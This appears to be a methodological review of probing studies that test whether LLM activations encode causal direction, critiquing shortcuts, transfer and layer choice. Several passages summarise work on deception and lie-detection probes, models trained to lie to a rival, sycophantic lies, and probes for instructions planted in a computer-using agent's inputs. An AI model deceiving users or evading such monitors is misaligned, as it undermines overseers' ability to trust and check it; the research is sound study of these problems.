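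A classifier using the average activation over the whole sentence distinguished the two directions better than one using only word counts, but a classifier using the adjective's own activation did slightly worse than the word-count classifier. This is only modest evidence that the activations carry causal direction, because the sentences match in frame but not in vocabulary. Crying is a typical reaction and being freed is a typical cause of one, and averaged activations would let a classifier generalise from "cried" to "wept", which word counts cannot do. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) revisited many of these cases and found that word distributions often contain strong signals even for subtle properties of a construction.

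*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) matches sentences more tightly, requiring the two sentences of a minimal pair to differ in exactly one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It avoids negation because inserting "not" shifts all the later tokens, so the two sentences no longer line up. Ding and Zhang's example of changing "vaccinated" to "not vaccinated" has this problem. Their forward and reverse questions do not, but they differ in word order.

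### Causal words

Ding and Zhang first used matched prompts to test whether their probe merely detects words such as "cause" and "influence". They took stories in which $a$ directly causes $b$ and removed the causal verbs, which changes the cue but keeps the label. They also added the words "a causes b" to stories with evidence against a direct link. There were 20 items of each kind, and the probe read layer 48 of Qwen2.5-14B.

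| Items | Correct answer | Share the probe accepted as "a causes b" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link, no causal words | accept | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |
| Causal words against the evidence | reject | 0.00 | 0.00–0.16 |
| Correlation only, older template | reject | 0.55 | 0.34–0.74 |
| Common cause, older template | reject | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |

The first two rows show the hoped-for result, since a probe that relied on causal vocabulary would get both backwards. However, Ding and Zhang describe these rates as "saturated by construction", because each item has only one correct answer under its template. If they mean that the probe could hardly have scored otherwise, the rows are not evidence. The rows count against the vocabulary explanation, with the usual uncertainty of 20 items, if they mean only that a perfect score was possible.

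In the other two rows, the probe wrongly accepted 11 of the 20 stories in which two things merely occur together, and all 20 in which a third factor causes both. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to the older templates, which did not properly separate $a \to b$ from $a \leftarrow c \to b$, and wrote a new set of questions to fix this.

### The six question families

The new set has six families of 24 items each. The question in every item is whether $a$ directly causes $b$. The table gives an invented example from each family, using the question "Does the pump make the light come on?"

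| Family | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge, no causal words | The state of the light is given by the equation light = pump. | Yes |
| Common cause | A timer switches on both the pump and the light. | No |
| Correlation only | The light is usually on when the pump is running. The two are not connected. | No |
| Causal words against the evidence | The manual says the pump causes the light to come on. Switching the pump by hand never affects the light. | No |
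| Observationally matched, direct | The light is on 82% of the time when the pump is running and 18% when it is not. When engineers switch the pump by hand, the figures are the same. | Yes |
| Observationally matched, common cause | The light is on 82% of the time when the pump is running and 18% when it is not. When engineers switch the pump by hand, the light is on 50% of the time either way. | No |

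The last two families are the most carefully matched. They report the same association between $a$ and $b$, and differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. It may seem odd that two such different mechanisms can produce the same association, so here is how it works for the pump. Suppose a hidden timer is on half the time, and the pump and the light each independently match it 90% of the time. When the pump is running, the light is on with probability

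$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82,$$

and when the pump is off, the light is on with probability 0.18. A pump that controlled the light directly, with some faults, could give exactly the same figures. Switching the pump by hand breaks its connection to the timer, so in the common-cause story the light then stays on half the time whatever the pump does.

The probe scored 1.000 on all six families for both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. Both models also answered every question correctly, with Yes to all 48 questions in the two direct families and No to all 96 in the other four.

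### What the perfect scores establish

The probe and the models' answers both score 100% on this stricter test, so there is no gap between them, although Ding and Zhang write that the gap "survives". The accuracy of the same model's answers supposedly dropped to about 0.5 in the causal-word test, which used two very similar kinds of item, so small differences in the templates must matter a lot.

The choice of layer also makes the probe's success less informative. The probes read the final layers, layer 48 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 32 in Mistral-7B, where the difference between the model's Yes and No scores is a linear readout. That readout was right every time, so at least one direction there had to separate the answers perfectly. A probe that found this direction would be detecting the answer the model was about to give.

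The models' correct answers are decent evidence that they can distinguish direct causes from other associations, at least in these templates, but it is less clear what the probe adds.

Each family has only one correct answer, so recognising the family is enough to predict the label. The split was by item, so the probe had seen other items from all six families during training. If stories from the equation template look alike in activation space, the probe can learn to answer Yes to them without using anything they state about the pump and the light. Even the matched pair may have this problem, depending on the exact wording of the templates. If all the common-cause versions contained a phrase such as "either way", the probe could predict the label from that phrase.

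The other problem is that the label marks the presence of a direct link and has little to do with its direction. The four No families have a common cause, no link, or misleading causal words. As Ding and Zhang describe them, none has an arrow from $b$ to $a$ as its defining feature, though the evidence in the causal-words family might include some. A probe that detected only whether $a$ and $b$ are directly linked could therefore answer every question correctly. Ding and Zhang base their claim that the probe reads causal direction on these questions, to avoid the main experiment's confound with question format. The six families remove much of that confound, but they mostly test whether a direct link is present.

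### Leaving families out

The best way to find out whether the probe recognises templates is to test it on families it was not trained on. Ding and Zhang did this twice, with opposite results.

In the first test, they trained the probe on the direct-edge family and the two observationally matched ones, then tested it on three others: common cause, correlation only, and causal words against the evidence. The correct answer to all 72 test items was No, and the probe output No every time, for an accuracy of 1.000. This is fairly good evidence, since Yes was correct for two thirds of the training items. But with no Yes items, the test could not show whether the probe can distinguish Yes from No on unfamiliar stories. A probe that output Yes only for stories resembling the two direct families it was trained on would also have scored 1.000.

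The second test left out both observationally matched families. The probe's accuracy on the direct family fell to 0.083, which matches 2 correct answers out of 24, while the model still answered every question correctly.

One would expect this from a probe that recognises templates. With the two matched families removed, the training data contained three families of No stories, and the only Yes stories left were written as equations. A rule that labels equations Yes and everything else No fits that data perfectly. The rule would label the matched direct stories No because they aren't written as equations, and the probe labelled 22 of the 24 No.

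Ding and Zhang call the result a limit of probe transfer and say that it isn't evidence about the hidden state. This is partly right, because the model's correct answers show that the final state still contained the information. But their claim is about what this kind of probe detects, and a probe that had learned to detect direct causal links from the four remaining families should not have missed nearly all of the links in a fifth.

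Another failure appeared in a version of the test with several phrasings, run on Qwen2.5-7B. Overall accuracy on held-out items was 0.917, but on correlation-only stories that mention the intervention first, the probe scored 0.167 and the model 0.375. The correct answer for these stories was always No, so the probe wrongly predicted a causal link in about five out of six of them. It may have learned to associate an early mention of an intervention with direct causation.

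This case also fits poorly with the idea that the probe finds a right answer that the model fails to output, because the model was usually wrong and the probe was wrong even more often. One result gives the idea some support. With terse phrasing, Mistral-7B answered Yes to every correlation-only question, while the probe correctly classified them all as No. But if the probe's training set included terse items from that family, it could have done this just by recognising the template.

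### How accuracy can fall far below one half

A probe that has learned nothing useful is often expected to score about 0.5, so a score of 0.083 (2 of 24 correct) looks strange. Random guessing would score that low or lower about once in 56,000 tries. A score this low can arise in two quite different ways.

The probe may have learned a cue that now predicts the wrong label. This happened in the two-feature example, where accuracy fell to 0.09 when the shortcut always disagreed with the label. That test set contained both labels, and the probe misclassified examples of each.

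The alternative needs no reversed cue, because it comes from testing on a single label. Suppose Yes is always correct and the probe's scores $w^\top h+b$ in this family are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The probe answers Yes when the score is above zero, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi(\mu/s).$$

An accuracy of 0.083 corresponds to $\mu\approx-1.4\,s$. Most of the family falls on the No side of the boundary, perhaps only because its wording differs from the training stories and shifts every activation in the same direction. A probe that answered No to everything would score 0 on this family and 1 on its common-cause partner, so neither score would be much evidence of whether the probe can tell the two apart.

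*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) deals with the same problem in models' Yes/No answers by reporting the lower of the accuracies on Yes items and No items. An average can hide the fact that one is near the ceiling and the other near the floor. For the two matched families, even a perfect score on the common-cause half would give an average of only

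$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2}{24}+\tfrac{24}{24}\right)\approx0.54,$$

so the probe's answers barely distinguished the two families at best.

The probe's scores might still have separated the direct stories from the common-cause ones. If the direct stories scored higher but all the scores were below zero, the probe vector would carry the right information and only the constant $b$ would be off. Villuri and colleagues found the same kind of misplaced threshold in models' Yes/No answers. If the two sets of scores overlapped completely, the probe vector would be useless for this distinction. Ding and Zhang report only the accuracy, but they say they have released the probe's score for each item, so someone could check.

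### The same evidence with a different question

Kong and Li (2026) applied the first kind of matching more strictly in *Same Evidence, Different Target*. Each pair repeats the same evidence word for word and changes only the causal question.

One pair of questions concerns a study in which researchers sent reminder letters at random to encourage people to install smart electricity meters. The letters can be used to estimate the meters' effect on electricity use only if they affect it in no other way. But they also contained tips on saving energy, and electricity use fell by 4.6% even in households that could not install a meter. This evidence challenges the assumption that the letters did not affect electricity use through the tips. The paired question is whether the letters affected electricity use by pressuring landlords to renovate, and the same evidence has no bearing on it.

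The possible labels are Favors, Challenges, Unresolved (the evidence is relevant but inconclusive) and Wrong Target (the evidence addresses a different question). Each of the 49 test pairs has one prompt labelled Favors or Challenges and one labelled Wrong Target. The evidence is favourable in 25 pairs and adverse in 24, and the pairs cover nine kinds of diagnostic check from causal research. Two human reviewers who had not seen the answers agreed on 95 of the 98 prompts, so the labels seem sound.

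These labels are related to causal direction but distinct from it. A model could correctly represent that letters affect electricity use, and not the reverse, and still apply a finding about energy tips to a question about landlords. The results don't show whether a probe can recover which event causes which, so this work is useful here mainly for its design and scoring.

Kong and Li fitted linear probes on a separate set of 144 prompts and read the last token after the second-to-last block of three models. They count a pair as recovered only if the probe gets both prompts right. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the probe is right about the first prompt of pair $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $b_i$ be the same for the second prompt. Then

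$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_{49}b_{49}}{49}.$$

They also report balanced accuracy, here the average of the accuracies on the three labels that occur in the test set.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered | 95% interval for recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.659 | 21 of 49 | 0.31–0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 21 of 49 | 0.29–0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 18 of 49 | 0.25–0.51 |

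Balanced accuracy alone would be misleading. A probe that detects only whether the evidence sounds favourable or adverse, and ignores the question, could get all the Favors and Challenges prompts right and all the Wrong Target prompts wrong. Its balanced accuracy would be $(1+1+0)/3\approx0.667$, slightly higher than that of any probe in the table, but it would not recover a single pair.

Kong and Li also tested whether part of the prompt was enough. Without the evidence, the Qwen2.5 probe's balanced accuracy was 0.320, about the same as always giving one answer, and it recovered no pairs. With only the evidence, its balanced accuracy was 0.498 and it again recovered no pairs, which was inevitable because the two prompts in each pair are identical without the question. The result without the evidence is more informative, because the two questions still differed and a probe could have learned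 which kinds of question tend to be the wrong target.

The score of 21 pairs can be compared with that of a probe that detects the tone of the evidence perfectly but outputs Wrong Target on a random share $q$ of prompts. Such a probe would recover a pair with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most one quarter, or about 12 pairs. The results for the two Qwen models are clearly better than this, while the interval for Llama just reaches it. Kong and Li also refitted the probes 1,000 times with scrambled training labels, and none of the scrambled probes recovered as many pairs as the real one. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the evidence fits the question, but a probe that fails on more than half the pairs is far from reliable.

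The probe also did better than the model's own answers. Taking the highest-scoring of the four answer letters recovered 4 pairs, and a linear classifier trained on the four letter scores recovered 8. Unlike Ding and Zhang's main comparison, apparently, this one uses the same prompts and labels for the probe and the answers. It gives some support to the idea that a hidden state can contain information the answer doesn't express. When Kong and Li removed each kind of diagnostic check from training before testing on it, the probe still recovered 21 pairs, with at least one from each kind. The same test gave 0.083 for the matched causal stories.

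One shortcut remains. In the smart-meter example, the evidence and the question it addresses both mention energy tips, whereas the other question's condition is about landlords. Counting the words that the evidence shares with the condition might identify many Wrong Target prompts. Three text-only classifiers recovered at most 4 pairs, but a linear classifier on word frequencies can't compare two parts of a prompt. A simple rule that counts shared words would be a better test.

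### When to score pairs

Scoring by pairs helps when the cue stays fixed within the pair. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses the same principle to study whether models represent options they did not choose. In one version of a small world, the first of two states leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the paired version, the states swap roles, while the labels and the chosen action stay the same. A probe that always favours one label can give the correct answer for only one of the two versions.

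Matching questions does not help when the surface cue changes along with the label. In Ding and Zhang's main experiment, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B recovered 79 of the 80 pairs, but a detector of question format would recover them too. To rule out the possibility that the probe detects only format, the prompts must vary the format independently of the answer.

### Eight prompts that separate direction from order

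Huang calls this approach "crossing" in his work on yes-no bias. Each factor varies independently, and every combination occurs equally often. For causal direction, the factors are which event is the cause, which event the story mentions first, and which event the question names first. Each factor has two values, so each pair of events needs eight prompts.

Each event should be a plausible cause of the other, as with stress and insomnia. The story also needs two connectives, one that puts the cause first ("leads to") and one that puts the effect first ("results from").

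| | Story | Question | Cause | First in story | First in question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stress leads to insomnia. | Does stress cause insomnia? | stress | stress | stress | Yes |
| 2 | Stress leads to insomnia. | Does insomnia cause stress? | stress | stress | insomnia | No |
| 3 | Insomnia results from stress. | Does stress cause insomnia? | stress | insomnia | stress | Yes |
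| 4 | Insomnia results from stress. | Does insomnia cause stress? | stress | insomnia | insomnia | No |
| 5 | Insomnia leads to stress. | Does stress cause insomnia? | insomnia | insomnia | stress | No |
| 6 | Insomnia leads to stress. | Does insomnia cause stress? | insomnia | insomnia | insomnia | Yes |
| 7 | Stress results from insomnia. | Does stress cause insomnia? | insomnia | stress | stress | No |
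| 8 | Stress results from insomnia. | Does insomnia cause stress? | insomnia | stress | insomnia | Yes |

The correct answer is Yes in four of the eight prompts, and every simple cue leaves it at even odds:

| Cue | Prompts with the cue | Correct answer Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Story mentions stress first | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 8 |
| Question names stress first | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3 |
| Story and question use the same order | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 6 |
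| Story says "leads to" | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 6 |
| Stress is the cause | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

Everyday beliefs don't help either. Someone convinced that stress causes insomnia and never the reverse would answer Yes to prompts 1, 3, 5 and 7 and No to the rest, getting four right.

To see why this works, write each feature as $+1$ or $-1$. Let $m=+1$ if the story mentions stress first, $q=+1$ if the question names stress first, and $k=+1$ if the connective is "leads to". Then stress is the cause when $km=+1$, and the correct answer is

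$$y=k\,m\,q,$$

with $+1$ for Yes. Knowing any two of the three factors leaves the answer completely open. To get it right, something has to combine the connective with the story's order, which gives the causal direction, and compare the result with the question.

A linear probe can't do this combining by itself. If the activations held only $k$, $m$ and $q$ as three separate features, logistic regression on complete sets of eight would give each a weight of zero and perform at chance. No choice of weights could get more than six of the eight right, because with the question fixed, the answer depends on whether $k$ and $m$ agree, and a straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations of the two correctly. Consistent accuracy above 0.75 would therefore mean that the model had done at least some of the combining before the probe read the activation.

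The strictest score counts a set as recovered only if all eight answers are right. Random guessing would achieve this in one set out of 256 on average, and a probe that used the three cues separately would never achieve it. All eight prompts should go into the same part of the data split, and confidence intervals should resample whole sets, as Kong and Li do with pairs. CausalFlip divides each pair between training and test data, which is a good way to expose memorisation but makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of what the probe learned in general.

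In this design, a successful probe could be detecting the model's upcoming Yes or No, since the label is the correct answer. Adding passive questions ("Is insomnia caused by stress?") would fix this but double the set to sixteen. The probe's label would then be whether the question names the cause first, which agrees with the correct answer in only half of the prompts. Stories with no causal link would also help separate the direction of a link from its existence. Joshi and colleagues used sentences such as "X neither causes nor is caused by Y" for this. With only two connectives, the probe might depend on those particular phrases, so a real dataset should use many and keep some of them for testing.

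The same eight prompts can also directly test the order explanation for Ding and Zhang's result. In prompts 1, 2, 5 and 6, the story mentions the cause first, as benchmark stories often do, and the answer is Yes exactly when the story and question use the same order. In prompts 3, 4, 7 and 8, the answer is Yes exactly when they use different orders. One could train a probe on the first set and test it on the second. A probe that had learned causal direction would score close to 1, while one that had learned to compare word order would score close to 0. A misplaced threshold could not push accuracy below 0.5, because each set has as many Yes answers as No answers.

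## Transfer to new wordings and datasets

Held-out items built from the training templates contain the same shortcuts as the training items. In a transfer test, the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on one kind of prompt, then applies them unchanged to prompts built another way. Cues found only in the training prompts then no longer raise the probe's accuracy.

A high score therefore rules out cues that differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not cues they share. A low score is harder to interpret, because the new prompts might not carry the label in linear form, might carry it along a different vector, or might carry it along the same vector but with all the scores shifted so that the constant $b$ is wrong. Refitting a probe on the new prompts shows whether they carry the label in linear form.

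### One question in five wordings

Ding and Zhang worded the questions about the 80 anti-commonsense items in five ways and trained probes on layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B. Each row below except the last gives the accuracy of a probe trained on one wording and tested on the others without refitting. The last row gives the held-out accuracy of probes fitted separately on each wording.

| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
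|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.000) | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | (1.000) | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | (1.000) | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | (1.000) | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | (1.000) |
| Same wording, held-out items | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.981 |

The figures in brackets are accuracies on the training data, so the bottom row is the right comparison. The 20 transfer accuracies average 0.672, and five of them are 0.5 or lower. This is poor, especially since each probe had been trained on every test story, with its labels, in a different wording.

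Four of the accuracies are exactly 0.500, or 80 correct answers out of 160. Random guessing would give exactly 80 only about 6% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain all four. The probe probably gave the same answer to every prompt, or at least to both questions about each story.

A shift in the activations could cause this, as it may have done for the held-out question family that scored 0.083. Suppose that the scores for forward and reverse questions lie on average $a$ standard deviations either side of the boundary, and that a new wording moves all of them by $s$ standard deviations. If the scores are normal, accuracy becomes

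$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(a+s)+\Phi(a-s)\big].$$

With $a=2$, accuracy is 0.977 without a shift, 0.75 with a shift of 2 and 0.51 with a shift of 4. The forward question about a story still scores above the reverse one as often as before, because the shift cancels in the comparison.

A shift probably isn't the whole explanation, because the matrix is far from symmetric. The probe trained on the original wording scores 0.838 on the passive one, but the probe trained on the passive wording scores 0.500 on the original. If the wordings shared a probe vector and differed only by a shift, the shift would be equally large in both directions and the accuracies would be about equal. The vectors therefore seem to differ too, unless one wording separates the questions much more widely than the other.

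The 0.838 is the most interesting figure in the table. The passive form of "does $c$ cause $e$?" is "is $e$ caused by $c$?", which names the effect first. If the passive template works this way, a probe that only compared the order of the names in the question with their order in the story would get nearly all the passive questions wrong, and no shift could raise its accuracy above 0.5.

This is the best evidence in the study that the probe detects more than word order. But it is a single result, and the probe trained on the short wording scored 0.500 on the same passive questions. A narrower shortcut also remains possible, in which the model identifies the event presented as the cause in the question and compares it with the event mentioned first in the story.

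The experiment also allows a fairer comparison between the probe and the model's own answers, whose accuracy ranged from 0.525 to 0.713. One of the model's accuracies, 0.619, is possible with 160 questions but not with 80, so the model was presumably scored on the same forward and reverse questions as the probe. The average gap between probe and model is 0.371, compared with about 0.5 in the main experiment. This smaller gap may still be largely due to a threshold that favours No. A model that answered No to every reverse question and Yes to a quarter of the forward ones, about as many as in one of the answer-format experiments, would score 0.625, the same as the model's accuracy on the original wording.

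### Exchanging commonsense and anti-commonsense items

Ding and Zhang also tested transfer with the wording fixed and the events changed, this time at layer 24. A probe trained on commonsense items scored 0.969 on anti-commonsense items, and one trained on anti-commonsense items scored 0.975 on commonsense ones, a difference of one question out of 160. Probes trained and tested within a single set did about as well, at 0.975 on commonsense items and 0.994 on anti-commonsense ones.

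They conclude that the probe does not depend on vocabulary specific to the commonsense items, which seems right. They also write that the two training sets yield the same direction in activation space, but this doesn't follow from the accuracies, because two quite different vectors can both classify the same prompts well.

Swapping the training and test sets cannot rule out a shortcut that both sets contain. In both, the question format matches the label, so a probe that detected only the format would score 1.000 in each direction. Such a probe would also produce the symmetric results that Ding and Zhang find reassuring.

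Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this problem "perfect aliasing", meaning that two labels agree on every training example. In the paper's game, a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so fitting a probe for one is the same calculation as fitting one for the other.

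The two labels differ only on rival prompts. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Testing this probe on more ally prompts would not have exposed the ambiguity, however varied their other content. The exchange between commonsense and anti-commonsense items has the same limitation.

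### An abstract signal or a template-dependent one

Ding and Zhang write in one appendix that the transfer results support the claim that the probe vector encodes "an abstract causal-direction signal". They base this on the exchange and on a transfer from CLadder to CounterBench that works well only at later layers. In another appendix, they judge the template matrix "FRAGILE", and in their limitations section they call the recovered direction "template-conditioned in its parameterization".

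These statements are partly compatible, since the exchange changes the events and the matrix changes the wording. But an abstract representation of causal direction should hold under both changes. "Does $c$ cause $e$?" and "is $e$ caused by $c$?" are about the same fact. The more modest description therefore fits Ding and Zhang's probes better, at least at layer 16. A later layer might transfer better between wordings, as it did between datasets.

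### A missing feature or a poorly estimated vector

A probe could fail to transfer to new wordings even if the model represents causal direction the same way under every wording. A probe trained on one wording may combine that feature with others that predict the label only in that wording.

A variation on the two-feature example shows how much damage this could do. Let one coordinate hold $y$ plus noise under every wording. Give each wording a coordinate of its own, which holds $2y$ plus noise under that wording and only noise under the others. A probe trained on one wording weights the two useful coordinates 1 to 2 and scores 0.987 on that wording. On any other wording, the second coordinate adds only noise, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt5)\approx0.67$. (The match with Ding and Zhang's average is a coincidence.)

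Now train the probe by least squares on $K$ wordings in equal numbers. The weight on each wording's own coordinate falls to $2/K$ times the weight on the shared one, and accuracy on a wording outside the training set becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{K+4}}\right).$$

If the wordings share a coordinate for causal direction, accuracy on a new wording is 0.67 after training on one wording and 0.76 after training on four, and it approaches 0.84 as more are added. Without a shared coordinate, it stays at 0.5 however many wordings the training set contains. Training on four wordings and testing on a fifth could therefore help show whether the shared feature is missing or the probe's vector is poorly estimated.

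A test for a shared coordinate has to use a wording that is absent from training. In this example, a probe trained on four wordings would score 0.84 on new items in those wordings even without a shared coordinate, by adding up four unrelated features. Ding and Zhang trained each probe in the matrix on a single wording, so their results leave open whether the wordings share a coordinate.

Research on probes for truth and deception shows that poorly estimated vectors are a real problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and applied it to reports about insider trading. Its AUC was 0.706, while a probe trained on the insider-trading data reached 0.936. Restricting the first probe to about 15 selected principal components of its training activations raised its AUC to 0.929, although its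 weights still came only from the role-playing data. Selecting the components required labelled insider-trading examples, so the result shows that a transferable vector existed, but not that researchers could have found it without those examples.

High accuracy on held-out items does little to protect against the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted on the prompt variant under test and the other on a reference variant. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally prompts. Surprisingly, the probe fitted on the variant under test failed on rival prompts, with an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit, while the reference probe scored 0.986 on the same prompts.

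*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task. A vector's performance on its own template strongly predicted its performance on others, so most failures came from weak vectors rather than incompatible templates. Ding and Zhang's probes don't follow this pattern, since the probe trained on the original wording had the lowest held-out accuracy of the five (0.963) but transferred best, averaging 0.816 on the other wordings.

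For truth, the feature itself seems to be missing under some wordings. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) that testing a frozen probe cannot show how robust a model's knowledge is, so they fitted new probes on statements altered by typos, unusual word order or translation. Even these probes separated true from false statements less well as the text became less like ordinary writing. But Ding and Zhang's refitted probes stayed above 0.96 on every wording, so each wording must carry some usable feature. Their texts were presumably all fluent, and the stories stated the relevant facts, whereas Haller and colleagues' models had to recall them.

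It remains uncertain whether the five wordings share that feature. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth probes trained on bare statements were almost orthogonal to those trained on questions about whether the same simple facts were correct. Probes trained on different versions of the request were closely aligned. All of Ding and Zhang's prompts contain a question, so one might have expected their probes to agree better than they did. Truth probes can also transfer between formats. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on raw text reached AUCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on statements in a chat format.

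Comparing probe vectors by their ordinary angle can itself mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead used

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it gives little weight to coordinates that hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between their datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two wordings with nearly orthogonal probe vectors might therefore still share a feature.

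Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance (AUC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. One vector can serve all the datasets, but it might combine several narrower features, since all the datasets were in its training data.

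### Training on several wordings

Two studies left some conditions out of training. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained a deception probe on plain replies and four styles, such as pirate talk, then tested it on four other styles. On the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the probe's average AUC across the unseen styles was 0.983. Kumar presents this as a recovery from 0.485, but the lower figure comes from a different layer. At the layer that gave 0.983, a probe trained without the extra styles reached 0.921, so adding them raised the AUC by only 0.062.

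Kumar's probe also did equally well whether or not the model had lied when told to. It may have learned to detect the instruction to lie. Every style included that instruction, so adding styles could not remove the cue.

A probe can also fail badly in some tests despite a much higher average score. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested probes that detect malicious instructions planted in the material a computer-using agent reads. Each test left one combination of template and position out of the training data, which still included the same template at other positions. For instructions planted in text, the average AUC was 0.768 for one kind of source and 0.787 for another, but the worst result was 0.233.

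For causal direction, the choice of wordings therefore matters more than their number. Ten active wordings would all name $c$ before $e$ in the forward question, so a probe that detects only word order would also succeed on an eleventh active wording. Mixing active and passive questions would make word order disagree with the label in part of the training data. Jayabahu did the equivalent by training on ally and rival prompts together, which raised the AUC for the true bit from 0.006 to 1.000, although the larger training set may have contributed. The order of events in the stories would have to vary too, as in the set of eight prompts about stress and insomnia.

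## How accuracy depends on the layer

Ding and Zhang tested new wordings only at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, where transfer was poor, so a probe at another layer might have done better. They varied the layer in one experiment, which tested transfer from CLadder to CounterBench, and accuracy ranged from chance to 91%.

### The sweep of Qwen2.5-7B

Ding and Zhang fitted a probe at every fourth layer on 160 forward and reverse questions about CLadder's commonsense stories. They measured its in-distribution accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, then applied the frozen probe to two sets of 160 CounterBench questions. The questions in the "adjacent" set are presumably about neighbouring events in a causal chain, and those in the "transitive" set about events further apart.

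| Layer | CounterBench, adjacent | CounterBench, transitive | CLadder, held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.975 |
| 12 | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.981 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

A probe at layer 0 scores exactly 0.500, because every prompt ends in the same token and the probe therefore gives every question the same answer. This is a useful check on the pipeline, since any other score would mean that the prompts differed in their last token or that something else had gone wrong. It does not test for shortcuts, because the probe's input at layer 0 contains no information about either word order or causal direction.

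After four blocks, the probe already gets 158 of the 160 questions right. The count stays between 156 and 159 from layer 4 to layer 24, so the peak at layer 16 is only one to three questions above the other layers in that range.

Accuracy that levels off this early is consistent with the probe reading a shallow cue. A few blocks are probably enough to match the names in the question with their earlier mentions and compare the order, whereas reasoning through several links should take more. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models follow a chain of facts by looking up the intermediate items layer by layer, and derived a minimum depth for this that grows with the number of steps.

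However, a model needs only one lookup to find a causal link that the story states outright. The quick rise in accuracy therefore fits a model that reads the direction from a sentence like "zory affects gwet" nearly as well as it fits one that registers only the order of the names. Four blocks seem much less likely to be enough for a calculation like the one about sisters and cholesterol. This is further evidence that the probe's label is forward or reverse rather than CLadder's own answer.

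In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They planned to read each probe at the earliest layer with the highest validation AUC. This rule selected a layer near the middle for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two of them. One of these two was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the instruction alone revealed the label.

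The researchers used another dataset to choose a later layer, layer 22, for this probe. At that layer, its AUC was 0.862 when truthful and false answers followed different system prompts, but only 0.438 when both followed the same one, so the probe still depended on the prompt.

### Why the curve stays flat

The residual stream explains how accuracy can stay high for 20 more blocks even if none of them works on causal direction. If $\Delta^{(k)}$ is what block $k$ adds to the vector at the last position, then for any probe vector $w$

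$$w^\top h^{(24)} = w^\top h^{(4)} + \sum_{k=5}^{24} w^\top \Delta^{(k)}.$$

Forward and reverse questions stay as far apart along $w$ as they were at layer 4 if the later blocks add little along $w$, or add about the same amount for every prompt. A flat accuracy curve is therefore not evidence that the later layers recompute or use the label.

Ding and Zhang fitted a new probe at every layer, so the probe at layer 24 may rely on something quite different from the probe at layer 4, and accuracy alone would not reveal this. They could check by applying the layer-4 probe vector to the layer-24 activations, refitting only the constant to allow for shifts. If the probe still worked, the original signal would have survived. They report no such test, although it would need only the activations they have already stored.

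### The late peak in transfer

The transfer columns do change with depth. Ding and Zhang describe transfer as near chance up to layer 16, which is fair for layers 4, 12 and 16 but not for layer 8. Guessing on 160 independent questions gives a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or 5.6 if the two questions about each story are always both right or both wrong. Layer 8's scores of 0.650 and 0.700 are too high to be explained by guessing. Transfer then jumps at layer 20, peaks at layer 24 and falls somewhat at layer 28.

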